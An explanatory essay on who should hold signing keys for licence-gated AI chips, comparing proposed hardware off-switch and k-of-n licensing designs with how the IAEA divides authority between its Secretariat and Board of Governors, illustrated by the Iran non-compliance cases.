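# Splitting authority between technical secretariats and governing boards of states, and who should hold AI compute keys

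## What are a secretariat, a governing board and a compute key?

Many international organisations divide their work between an expert staff, which establishes the facts, and a board of member states, which decides how to respond. The best-known case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would apply this arrangement to computing power. Developers train the most capable AI systems on specialised chips, sometimes more than 100,000 of them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

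Some of the proposals would build the control into the chips. Such a chip would do ordinary work freely but would run a very large computation only with a signed digital permission. The signer could be the impartial staff of an international body, the governments on its board, or both together. Engineers have so far produced only designs and prototypes, but the choice of signer affects how they should design the chips.

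### The two bodies

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation, led by a head often called the Director General. Its members owe their duty to the organisation, not to their own governments, so a Brazilian inspector at the IAEA answers to the agency's Director General rather than to the Brazilian government. A governing board is a body of member states, each represented by a government delegate, that takes the organisation's main decisions. The French member of the IAEA's Board of Governors, for example, legitimately votes as the French government instructs.

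A secretariat mainly produces findings, which state a fact, such as "the material is unaccounted for", or report that the staff could not verify something. A board mainly makes decisions, which have legal or practical consequences, such as declaring a breach or refusing a licence. Findings need technical credibility, meaning that other people have good reason to believe they are competent and unbiased, while decisions that bind others need political legitimacy, meaning that the body has an accepted right to make them. A chemist who measures uranium in a swab can have complete technical credibility and still have no right to impose sanctions.

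A body is captured when it serves one state, bloc or firm instead of its mandate. A secretariat would be captured if it left an awkward measurement out of its report because a large donor had complained. A board would be captured if a majority voted to protect an ally regardless of what the report contained.

### Five acts in one application

People who talk about "controlling" AI computation often treat five separate acts as one. A proposal that "the agency should decide whether the laboratory may go ahead" could refer to any of them. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a group of states has agreed to license runs of that size.

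Before the laboratory applies, the states agree that any training run above 10²⁶ operations needs a licence, and that an applicant must first complete five safety tests on its previous model. The threshold is realistic. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10²⁵, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Setting the threshold is more than a technical choice, because it determines which companies and countries carry the burden.

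The inspectors' job is to find the facts. They visit the data centre, count the chips, work out from the laboratory's plan how many operations the run will take, and read the test records. They report, without accusing the laboratory of anything, that the run will exceed the threshold, that the laboratory completed four of the tests, and that they could not verify the fifth because a log is missing.

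Judging whether there is a breach means comparing the report with the rule. If the rule requires five completed tests, the laboratory may have complied and then lost a file, but if it requires five documented tests, the laboratory has broken it. People who accept the same facts can disagree in good faith about what the rule means and how much doubt to tolerate.

Even when everyone agrees that a laboratory has breached the rules, the deciding body must still choose a response. It could refuse the licence, grant one for a smaller run, or give the laboratory thirty days to repeat the test. It will probably consider matters on which inspectors have no special knowledge, such as whether a rival laboratory got lenient treatment last year and what the applicant's home government will do in reply.

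Somebody must then carry out the decision. In most fields this takes time and further cooperation, because officials must turn a refusal into a customs order or a fine, and a state that dislikes the decision may not act on it. With chips that need a signed licence, whoever holds the signing key can grant a licence by signing it or refuse one by not signing, without anybody else's help. Unless something else prevents it, the key holder could do this with no rule, finding or judgement behind the choice.

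### How a signed licence works

A compute key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign digital permissions. AI chips check these permissions before they run a restricted computation or accept new rules. A licence is one of these permissions, usually with a time limit. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for chips and compared them with the product licences that unlock paid software (CNAS, 2024). A security module on the chip would need a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically.

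The signing relies on public-key cryptography, which uses two matching numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from the holder of the private key, but cannot produce such a signature. A chip can therefore carry the public key openly, while the private key stays with the person or office that gives permission.

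Petrie (2025) gives a circuit-level design for this in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The manufacturer would fix the public key permanently into the chip's wiring. A small circuit, called a security block, generates a large single-use random number, or nonce. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, the party that holds the private key. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The security block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to a counter that holds the usage allowance. Each operation reduces the counter by one, and at zero the block halts the part of the chip it controls. The counter also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Because each licence matches one nonce, it cannot be reused.

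Petrie would scatter thousands of these blocks across each chip, with every block making its own check. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about half of one per cent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

A licence's expiry matters as much as its signature. Petrie's design is a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving, because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is not connected to the internet. The default rule, as lawyers would call it, is therefore that the chip stops if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree. If chips instead ran until somebody disabled them, the same deadlock would let the laboratory carry on. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to repair a broken connection. If the laboratory's run took three months and each licence lasted a week, the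 authoriser would have about thirteen chances to refuse.

The licence in Petrie's design covers any use of the chip, while the rule in the example applies only to large runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could limit the licence requirement to large runs. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the instructions and data passing between the chip and the outside world. This processor could add up the operations in a training run across many chips and require an unexpired licence only above a threshold.

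The second processor would also take in new rules. In one version, it would need a software update about every three months and would block the chip if none arrived. An approver is a party whose signature the chips require before they accept a change of rules. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that could be, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An approver's signature belongs to the first of the laboratory's five acts, setting the rule, and a licence signature belongs to the last, carrying out a decision. There is no technical reason to give both powers to the same people. A party that could only sign licences would have to work with the 10²⁶ threshold, while approvers could lower it to 10²⁴ and so require licences from many laboratories that had never needed one.

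### Sharing a key among several holders

A chip can also require more than one signature. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n key holders must sign before a permission is valid. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on halting AI agents, adds the condition that each signer counts only once towards k.

Under a 2-of-3 rule with keys at offices A, B and C, a laboratory's licence is valid if any two offices sign it. No office can grant or block a licence alone, and if a strike closes one office, the other two can still license the run.

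If k of n key holders must sign to grant a licence, n − k + 1 refusals block it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, granting and blocking each take two holders. Under 3-of-3, any one holder can veto a licence. Under 1-of-3, any one holder can grant a licence, and blocking it takes all three. The signatures needed to grant a licence and the refusals needed to block it always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed set of holders, each extra signature required to guard against reckless licences reduces by one the number of refusals needed to obstruct a licence.

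The arithmetic also works only if the holders decide independently. If A and B both take instructions from the same government, that government can control the key under a 2-of-3 rule.

### How far the hardware had got by late 2026

These controls remain proposals and prototypes. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware-level mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari rated off-switches built into chips as "requires R&D". Shared control of training runs, in which several parties must sign before a run begins, was rated "speculative". Ansari found no prototype of it, and no settled answer to how the signatories would be chosen or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

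Some of the parts already exist. The H100 contains keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture, and it checks that its low-level software carries a valid signature. Intel sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features for paying customers. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, implements an off-switch in chip-design code for two graphics-processor designs and verifies that it works. The switch disables or slows the processor when an outside monitor sends an authenticated trigger, so it can stop a chip but is not a licensing system. Ansari's survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in 2026, that would be sometime between 2031 and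 2034.

Companies and governments have moved faster on checking where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make exporters fit chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. In mid-November, legislators were still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements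 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

None of this makes a chip require permission to run, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has opposed going that far. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The word "licence" can mislead here. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) describes new US licensing requirements for shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. These licences are legal permits to export the goods, and a chip smuggled without one works just as well.

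### Why the holder matters

A sole holder of a compute key could use it to favour itself or shut out rivals. If the government of the laboratory's own country held the only key, it could license its own companies within the hour and leave a foreign competitor's application unanswered. It would not need to falsify a finding or declare a breach, since the chips stop when a licence expires. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it would give one party leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create a neutral third party that all the major powers would trust with such authority. A manufacturer, the other holder CNAS had in mind, has its own customers and competitors. Petrie treats the authorisation decision as outside the scope of the off-switch design, and mentions domestic regulators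 and the parties to an international agreement only as options.

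## How does the IAEA divide authority between its staff and its Board?

All IAEA member states meet once a year in the General Conference. Between those meetings, a 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency. The Secretariat, under the Director General, does the daily work, including inspections.

Two legal texts divide authority between the IAEA's staff and its Board. The first is the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, which entered into force in July 1957 and appears in full in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The second is INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for safeguards agreements with states that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. These states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in their safeguards agreements they accept IAEA checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

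The drafters of the IAEA Statute expected the agency to supply nuclear material and equipment and then check how states used them. Article XII, on safeguards, therefore refers to "recipient" states, and one of its penalties is that they must return what they received. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 had to fit these rules to states that had received nothing from the agency. According to *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022), the negotiators treated the detailed inspection rights in Article XII.A as depending on each state's agreement, but left the powers in Article XII.C untouched.

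### From an inspector's measurement to the Security Council

Under INFCIRC/153, a state must record how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains in each "material balance area", such as a fuel plant or a section of one. Inspectors examine these records and take their own measurements. For each area, they report the "material unaccounted for", the gap between the quantity in the records and the quantity actually there, along with the margin of error.

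Suppose a plant's records show 500 kilograms of plutonium and a stocktake finds 498. If the measurements are accurate to within 3 kilograms, the gap may be just measurement error. If they are accurate to within half a kilogram, the gap is probably real, but the figure alone does not show whether the plutonium is stuck in the pipework, lost in waste or diverted for weapons.

Under Article XII.C, inspectors who conclude that a state has broken its safeguards agreement report the breach, formally called "non-compliance", to the Director General. The Director General must "thereupon" transmit the report to the Board, and nothing in the article allows the Director General to withhold it. The Secretariat has some latitude before inspectors report non-compliance. Inspectors often find inconsistencies that a state can readily explain, and Carlson notes that the Secretariat has settled some less serious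 cases of undeclared nuclear material without involving the Board.

The Board then decides whether non-compliance has occurred. Diplomats confusingly call this verdict a "finding of non-compliance", although it is a decision.

If the Board finds non-compliance, Article XII.C gives it little choice. The Board "shall" call on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and "shall" report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. This report is the referral. If the state does not remedy the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may also cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend the membership rights of a state that persistently violates its obligations, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority. The IAEA cannot impose general economic sanctions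 or use force, so stronger measures depend on the Security Council.

The IAEA's staff and Board both judge compliance, but only the Board's judgement triggers a referral. Article XII.C makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", which requires them to interpret a state's obligations as well as measure its nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 gives the staff a narrower role, in which the "technical conclusion" of the agency's checks is the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy of that figure.

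The staff also cannot take their case to the public. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must keep what it learns in a state confidential, though it may give the Board the specific information the Board needs. To publish even a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA needs a Board decision and the consent of the states directly concerned.

Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides a second route to the Security Council, which does not require a finding of non-compliance. If the agency's work raises questions within the Council's competence, "the Agency shall notify the Security Council". The article does not specify who acts for "the Agency", but Article VI gives the Board the authority to carry out the agency's functions, so the Board would normally decide.

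### When the agency cannot verify

Inspectors are more likely to find a locked building, an incomplete record or unexplained traces of uranium than a finished bomb. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 expected this, and paragraph 19 allows the Board to act without proof that nuclear material has been diverted to weapons or another prohibited purpose.

Under paragraph 19, the Board examines the information that the Director General has reported. If it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no ..." to nuclear weapons, it may make the same reports as under Article XII.C, including the one to the Security Council, and may take the article's other measures where they apply. In the plutonium example, the Board could act without showing that the missing 2 kilograms had gone to a weapons workshop, because the agency had tried and failed to rule that out.

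To protect the state, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply any that is missing. Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted to shield states from trivial complaints, but also intended a state's failure to use this opportunity to give the Board a further reason to act. Carlson adds that the Board cannot simply treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the evidence must make diversion more likely than not.

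If the Board acts under paragraph 19, the state has little legal recourse. Either side can take most other disputes about a safeguards agreement to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both. INFCIRC/153 excludes from arbitration disputes about a Board finding under paragraph 19 or about what the Board does as a result.

Lawyers can disagree about the word "may" in paragraph 19. Article XII.C obliges the Board to report non-compliance, but on a plain reading paragraph 19 lets the Board conclude that the agency cannot verify and then report nothing. Carlson argues instead that "may" permits the Board to treat sufficient suspicion as non-compliance, which it must then report. Carlson relies on a history of the negotiations written by US participants and checked by participants from other states. This is good evidence of what the negotiators intended, but it is not conclusive because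 the official records are not available. Even if Carlson is right, the Board keeps some discretion, because it has to report only once it decides to call the situation non-compliance.

### Special inspections and urgent demands

In routine inspections, staff have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the records that the state keeps under the agreement. INFCIRC/153 also limits inspection time, which for each reactor may not exceed one-sixth of one person's working year annually. If the state objects to an inspector, the agency must propose others. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

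A special inspection goes beyond the effort or locations of routine inspections. The agency may seek one if it considers the state's information and explanations, and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for it to do its job. It may also seek one to check a special report, which a state files after an unusual event such as a possible loss of material.

However, the staff must consult the state before visiting a new site, and they get this additional access only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board for discussion or to arbitration, either of which could take a long time.

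Paragraph 18 gives the Board a faster route. If the Director General reports to the Board and the Board decides that some action by the state, such as opening a particular building, is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration is under way. If the state still refuses, the agency probably cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and the Board can move on to paragraph 19. Carlson goes further and regards refusing a special inspection, or a demand under paragraph 18, as a fundamental violation in itself, which would mean the Board need not reach any conclusion about diversion.

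Staff identify when access is needed and request it, but only the Board can formally demand it. Neither can force a state to grant it. Outsiders sometimes press the agency to start this process, as the Washington Institute, a US think tank, did over Syria's bombed site at Deir Al-Zour, but the agency decides whether to do so.

### Who sits on the Board

The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members to two-year terms, choosing 11 each year. The other 13 seats go to states designated as among the most advanced in nuclear technology. A designation lasts one year, and the outgoing Board can renew it indefinitely, whereas an elected member cannot stand for the next term.

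Under Article VI.A.1, the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", taking into account the production of source materials (essentially natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium). The article also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced state in any area that has none of the ten.

There are 13 designated members because the ten most advanced states come from five of the areas (North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, and the Far East), which leaves one place each for Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific. The Statute does not itself specify the number 13. If the ten were in only four areas, there would be 14 designated members and a Board of 36.

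Governments apply this test, although it sounds technical. The Statute gives the Secretariat no part in the ranking and contains no scale for measuring how advanced a state is. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes several attempts to create one. In 1969 Belgium proposed counting installed nuclear power capacity and activity in the fuel cycle. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. From 1995 an expert group found fair support for a set of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The Board still has no agreed formula.

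A state's conduct is not part of the test for designation either. When the Board made its designations for 2026–27 in June 2026, the European Union (2026) acknowledged that they were based on Article VI.A.1 but called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate the sovereignty of another IAEA member.

The designated group changes slowly. In 1973 it consisted of Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. China became the thirteenth member in 1984. Most of the same states hold these seats today, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. A few seats move between states. Brazil was the designated Latin American member in 1957 and 1973, and Argentina was in 1963. Brazil's election to an ordinary seat in 2026 suggests that Argentina has the designated seat again.

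The Board's elected members for 2026–27 were chosen in two elections, one in September 2025 and one on 17 September 2026. The IAEA (2025) announced the results of the first, and a Chinese-language notice, Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), lists the states that won seats in the second.

| Area | Guaranteed elected seats | Serving until 2027 | Serving until 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico |
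| Western Europe | 4 | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia |
| Africa | 4 | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | none | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | 1 | Philippines | none |

The guaranteed seats add up to 20. Two more seats move between areas, and in 2026–27 they go to a third member from the Middle East and South Asia and a second from South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has no elected seats, because its two leading nuclear states, the United States and Canada, hold designated ones.

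The states in each area usually settle among themselves whose turn it is to serve on the Board. A state that belongs to no area group cannot stand for election, and the Secretariat has no say in who belongs. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join a group before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference. Mayhew counts twelve states that still have no area.

In 1999 the General Conference adopted an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. It has not entered into force. Two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The Board must also adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm the list with 90 per cent of the votes. No such list exists, partly because Arab states have objected to Israel's inclusion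 in the Middle East and South Asia area.

Acceptances of the amendment rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. The number required for it to enter into force rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or about four every three years, because new states kept joining the agency. If both trends continue, the gap will widen each year.

### How the Board votes

Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Under Article VI.E, the Board sets the amount of the budget by a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting". It decides other questions, including non-compliance, by a simple majority of those members, and can by the same majority add to the kinds of question that need two-thirds. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, or 24 of the Board's 35.

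In June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The 33 members who took part, out of 35, were easily enough for a quorum. Fewer than 35 members may be able to vote, because a state that owes at least two years' contributions normally loses its vote. Members who abstain normally do not count as "present and voting", so a majority was 12 of 22 votes, and the resolution received seven more than it needed.

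The Statute contains no rule on how to count abstentions, but counting them would not have changed the result. A majority would be 17 if all 33 members counted and 18 if all 35 seats counted, and the resolution would still have passed by one vote at the higher threshold.

Whether abstentions count could matter in a closer vote. A motion with 12 in favour, 8 against and 13 abstentions passes if abstentions are excluded, because 12 is a majority of 20, but fails if they count, because 12 is less than half of 33. A budget needs two-thirds, so one with 19 in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions would also pass only if abstentions are excluded.

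The Board normally does not count abstentions, so the number of votes needed to carry a motion varies. If 24 members were present and 21 abstained, a vote of two to one would be enough. Under a k-of-n rule, the number of signatures needed is fixed. A government that abstains at the IAEA therefore makes it easier for the others to decide, while a key holder that does not sign makes it harder.

### What ties the staff to the Board

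The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval. Under Article VII.B, the Director General is responsible for hiring and organising the staff, but is "subject to the control of" the Board and must follow its regulations, which also cover staff pay and dismissal. The Director General drafts the budget, but the Board decides what to submit to the General Conference.

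Article VII.F bars the Director General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions "from any source external to the Agency", and commits each member state not to try to influence them in their work. When hiring, the agency must put competence and integrity first, but must also consider geographical spread and members' contributions.

The word "external" covers governments acting individually but not the Board, which is part of the agency. If the French governor telephoned an inspector and asked for a laboratory to be left off the inspection list, the inspector would have to ignore the request, because it would be an instruction from a government. If a majority of the Board adopted a resolution telling the Director General to change inspection priorities, the Board would be using the control over the Director General that Article VII.B gives it.

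Nothing in Article VII expressly prevents the Board from ordering the staff to change a finding. But an order to suppress or rewrite a report would conflict with Article XII.C, which makes the inspectors responsible for determining compliance and requires them to report "any" non-compliance. The most reasonable reading is that the Board controls how the agency operates, while the inspectors remain responsible for what they report. However, the Statute draws no explicit line between the two, and a Board unhappy with the Secretariat's findings would still choose the next Director General.

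### What the texts leave undefined

"Non-compliance" is the most important term in this system, but neither the IAEA Statute nor INFCIRC/153 defines it. The term does not appear in INFCIRC/153, though paragraph 19 refers to Article XII.C of the Statute, which uses it. Carlson proposes defining it as a material breach, meaning one that undermines the agreement's purpose and is serious enough to deserve the Security Council's attention. The obvious examples are diversion and refusal to cooperate.

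Failure to declare nuclear material is harder to classify. Each state must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, so a strict reader could treat any omission as non-compliance, but the Board has not. By 2022 it had reported six states for non-compliance. It did not find non-compliance over undeclared activities in South Korea in 2004 or in Egypt between 2005 and 2008, although it considered the breaches very serious.

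Carlson suggests how to tell such cases apart. The agency should first presume that an omission might be part of an attempt to divert material, so that the state has to explain it. The Board should then look at the type and quantity of material, whether it would fit a plausible route to a bomb, and any signs of research useful for weapons. Poor training or a weak national regulator might explain a missing entry in the accounts, but would hardly explain an undeclared enrichment plant.

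Some vagueness is useful, because no drafter can foresee every case and a rigid definition could force the Board to refer a clerical error to the Security Council. But vagueness also means that two states with similar breaches may get different verdicts, with no rule to explain why. Carlson thinks this could damage the credibility of safeguards and wants the IAEA and its members to agree on a common understanding. A more precise definition would also shift authority to the staff, because their report would do more to settle the outcome and the Board would have less room to weigh other considerations.

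The texts are also vague about time. Under Article XII.C, the Director General must pass on the inspectors' report "thereupon", the state must remedy its breach "forthwith", and the Board may impose further measures if the state has not corrected the problem "within a reasonable time". The texts set no time limit for the Board to decide whether a report shows non-compliance, or to make the referral. The Board could discuss a report for years before deciding, or find non-compliance at one meeting and send the referral after a later one.

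There is also no rule for what happens if the Board cannot agree. Without a majority, the Board reaches no verdict and makes no referral, and the state's nuclear plants keep running. In Petrie's off-switch design, deadlock has the opposite effect and stops the chip.

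## How has the IAEA's division worked in real cases?

The Board has reported six states to the Security Council for non-compliance, including North Korea and Iran twice each. It reported Iraq in 1991, after inspectors with a Security Council mandate uncovered a secret enrichment programme. It reported Romania in 1992, after a new government disclosed that its communist predecessor had separated a small amount of plutonium. It later reported North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The staff also reported undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt, but the Board did not find either state non-compliant.

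The table lists the cases since 1993, except the second report on North Korea in 2003. It gives votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| State | Staff report | Verdict of non-compliance | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | February 1993 | 1 April 1993 (28–2–4) | Same resolution |
| Iran | November 2003 | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) |
| Libya | February 2004 | 10 March 2004 (no vote) | Same resolution |
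| South Korea | November 2004 | None | None |
| Egypt | February 2005 | None | None |
| Syria | May 2011 | 9 June 2011 (17–6–11) | Same resolution |
| Iran | May 2025 | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) |

Only Iran had an interval between verdict and referral, of 133 days the first time and 454 the second.

### Iran from 2003 to 2006

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. After a year of inspections, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. It had breached its safeguards agreement by enriching small amounts of uranium and separating a little plutonium without telling the agency. He added that there was so far no evidence linking this work to a weapons programme.

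The Board could have called this non-compliance, which would have triggered a referral. Instead, on 26 November 2003, it adopted without a vote a resolution that deplored Iran's "breaches" but avoided that term. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral would have put the suspension at risk.

The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the next month, with only Venezuela voting against. The resolution cited breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003, but that the Board had not then found to be non-compliance.

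Even then the Board put off the referral, saying it would address the "timing and content" of its report to the Security Council later. In January 2006 Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and restarted enrichment research, and on 4 February the Board voted to refer Iran to the Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, voted in favour.

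Those two votes mattered more than the 133 days, because both states can veto action in the Security Council. The Council first required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then adopted a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal.

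The referral also reduced inspectors' access. Iran had voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, since December 2003. It stopped in February 2006, the month of the referral, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### The finding of June 2025

The later case began in 2019, when inspectors took samples at a site Iran had never declared. The samples contained particles of processed uranium, and inspectors later found traces at other undeclared sites. Six years later, according to Newsday, Iran had still not given what the agency called "technically credible answers" about where the material came from and where it was.

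In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full account, and it received his report, GOV/2025/25, on 31 May 2025. Grossi concluded that three of the undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran in secret until the early 2000s, and that some of the work there had used undeclared nuclear material. He reported no credible sign that such a programme was continuing. According to the IAEA's later summary of the report, undeclared material might still be in Iran, and without Iran's help the agency could not give assurance that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

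In the report, the staff described Iran's past conduct and said they could not verify the present position. They did not show that Iran was building a bomb. Twelve days later, on 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso voting against. The same resolution found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which is the test in paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, and declared action by Iran "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18. The Board put off referring Iran to the Security Council, reusing its 2005 wording about "timing and content".

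The Board adopted this verdict on 12 June 2025, according to its resolution of 10 June 2026, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Some accounts, including the Arms Control Association's, incorrectly date it to June 2026.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

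The attacks created a second problem, much larger than the old traces. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. That is enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to the Reuters report *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The agency aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of such uranium within a month. When the Board finally voted to refer Iran, inspectors had not checked this stockpile for almost fifteen months.

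### Fifteen months of deferral

Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored both the finding of non-compliance and the referral. In their statement introducing the referral, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said that the Board has a "mandatory obligation" to report such a finding, but that in June 2025 "the Board deferred its statutory reporting obligation" to give Iran time to choose a different path. By their account, the Board again did not report the finding in September 2025, November 2025, March 2026 or June 2026.

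In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the Board voted 19–3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information from Iran about its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. Russia, China and Niger voted against, with Niger replacing Burkina Faso among the opponents, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. By the March 2026 session, Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21–3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The Board said it was ready to take up the postponed report but did not send it. Venezuela could not take part in that vote, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

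The delay brought limited access for a short time. Between late August and mid-November 2025, Iran allowed inspections at the Bushehr power plant and some other undamaged facilities, but none at the bombed ones. Iranian officials had already called the Cairo agreement void, and Iran formally ended it after the November resolution. The sponsors said Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the three months before the referral.

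Nobody can know whether an immediate referral would have worked better. It might have led Iran to end even the inspections at Bushehr, as the 2006 referral led it to stop applying the Additional Protocol. The attacks and the second war probably influenced Iran's conduct more than anything the Board did. But the sponsors concluded that more time was unlikely to change Iran's course, and they could have concluded this earlier in 2026.

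### Did the Board have to report Iran?

On 9 September 2026 the Board asked Grossi to send its resolutions on Iran and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against, and eight abstained. One member could not vote because it was behind with its contributions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

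The sponsors argue that the Board had to make the referral after its verdict, because Article XII.C provides that the Board "shall" report non-compliance. In a second statement for the same four governments, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) called the referral a procedural step that the Statute required and praised the Board for its "patience and prudence in postponing this mandatory action".

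These positions can both be right if the Board must report but may choose when. This reading is possible because the Statute sets no deadline for the referral. In practice, it leaves the Board free not to report, because the duty has no effect until a majority votes to carry it out.

The word "mandatory" may still have helped the sponsors, who could tell hesitant governments that a vote in favour would complete a procedure, not choose a punishment. The same 35 states sat on the Board in June and September 2026, and votes in favour rose from 21 to 23 while abstentions fell from ten to eight. But Iran also shut inspectors out completely between the two votes, so the legal argument may not have changed those governments' minds.

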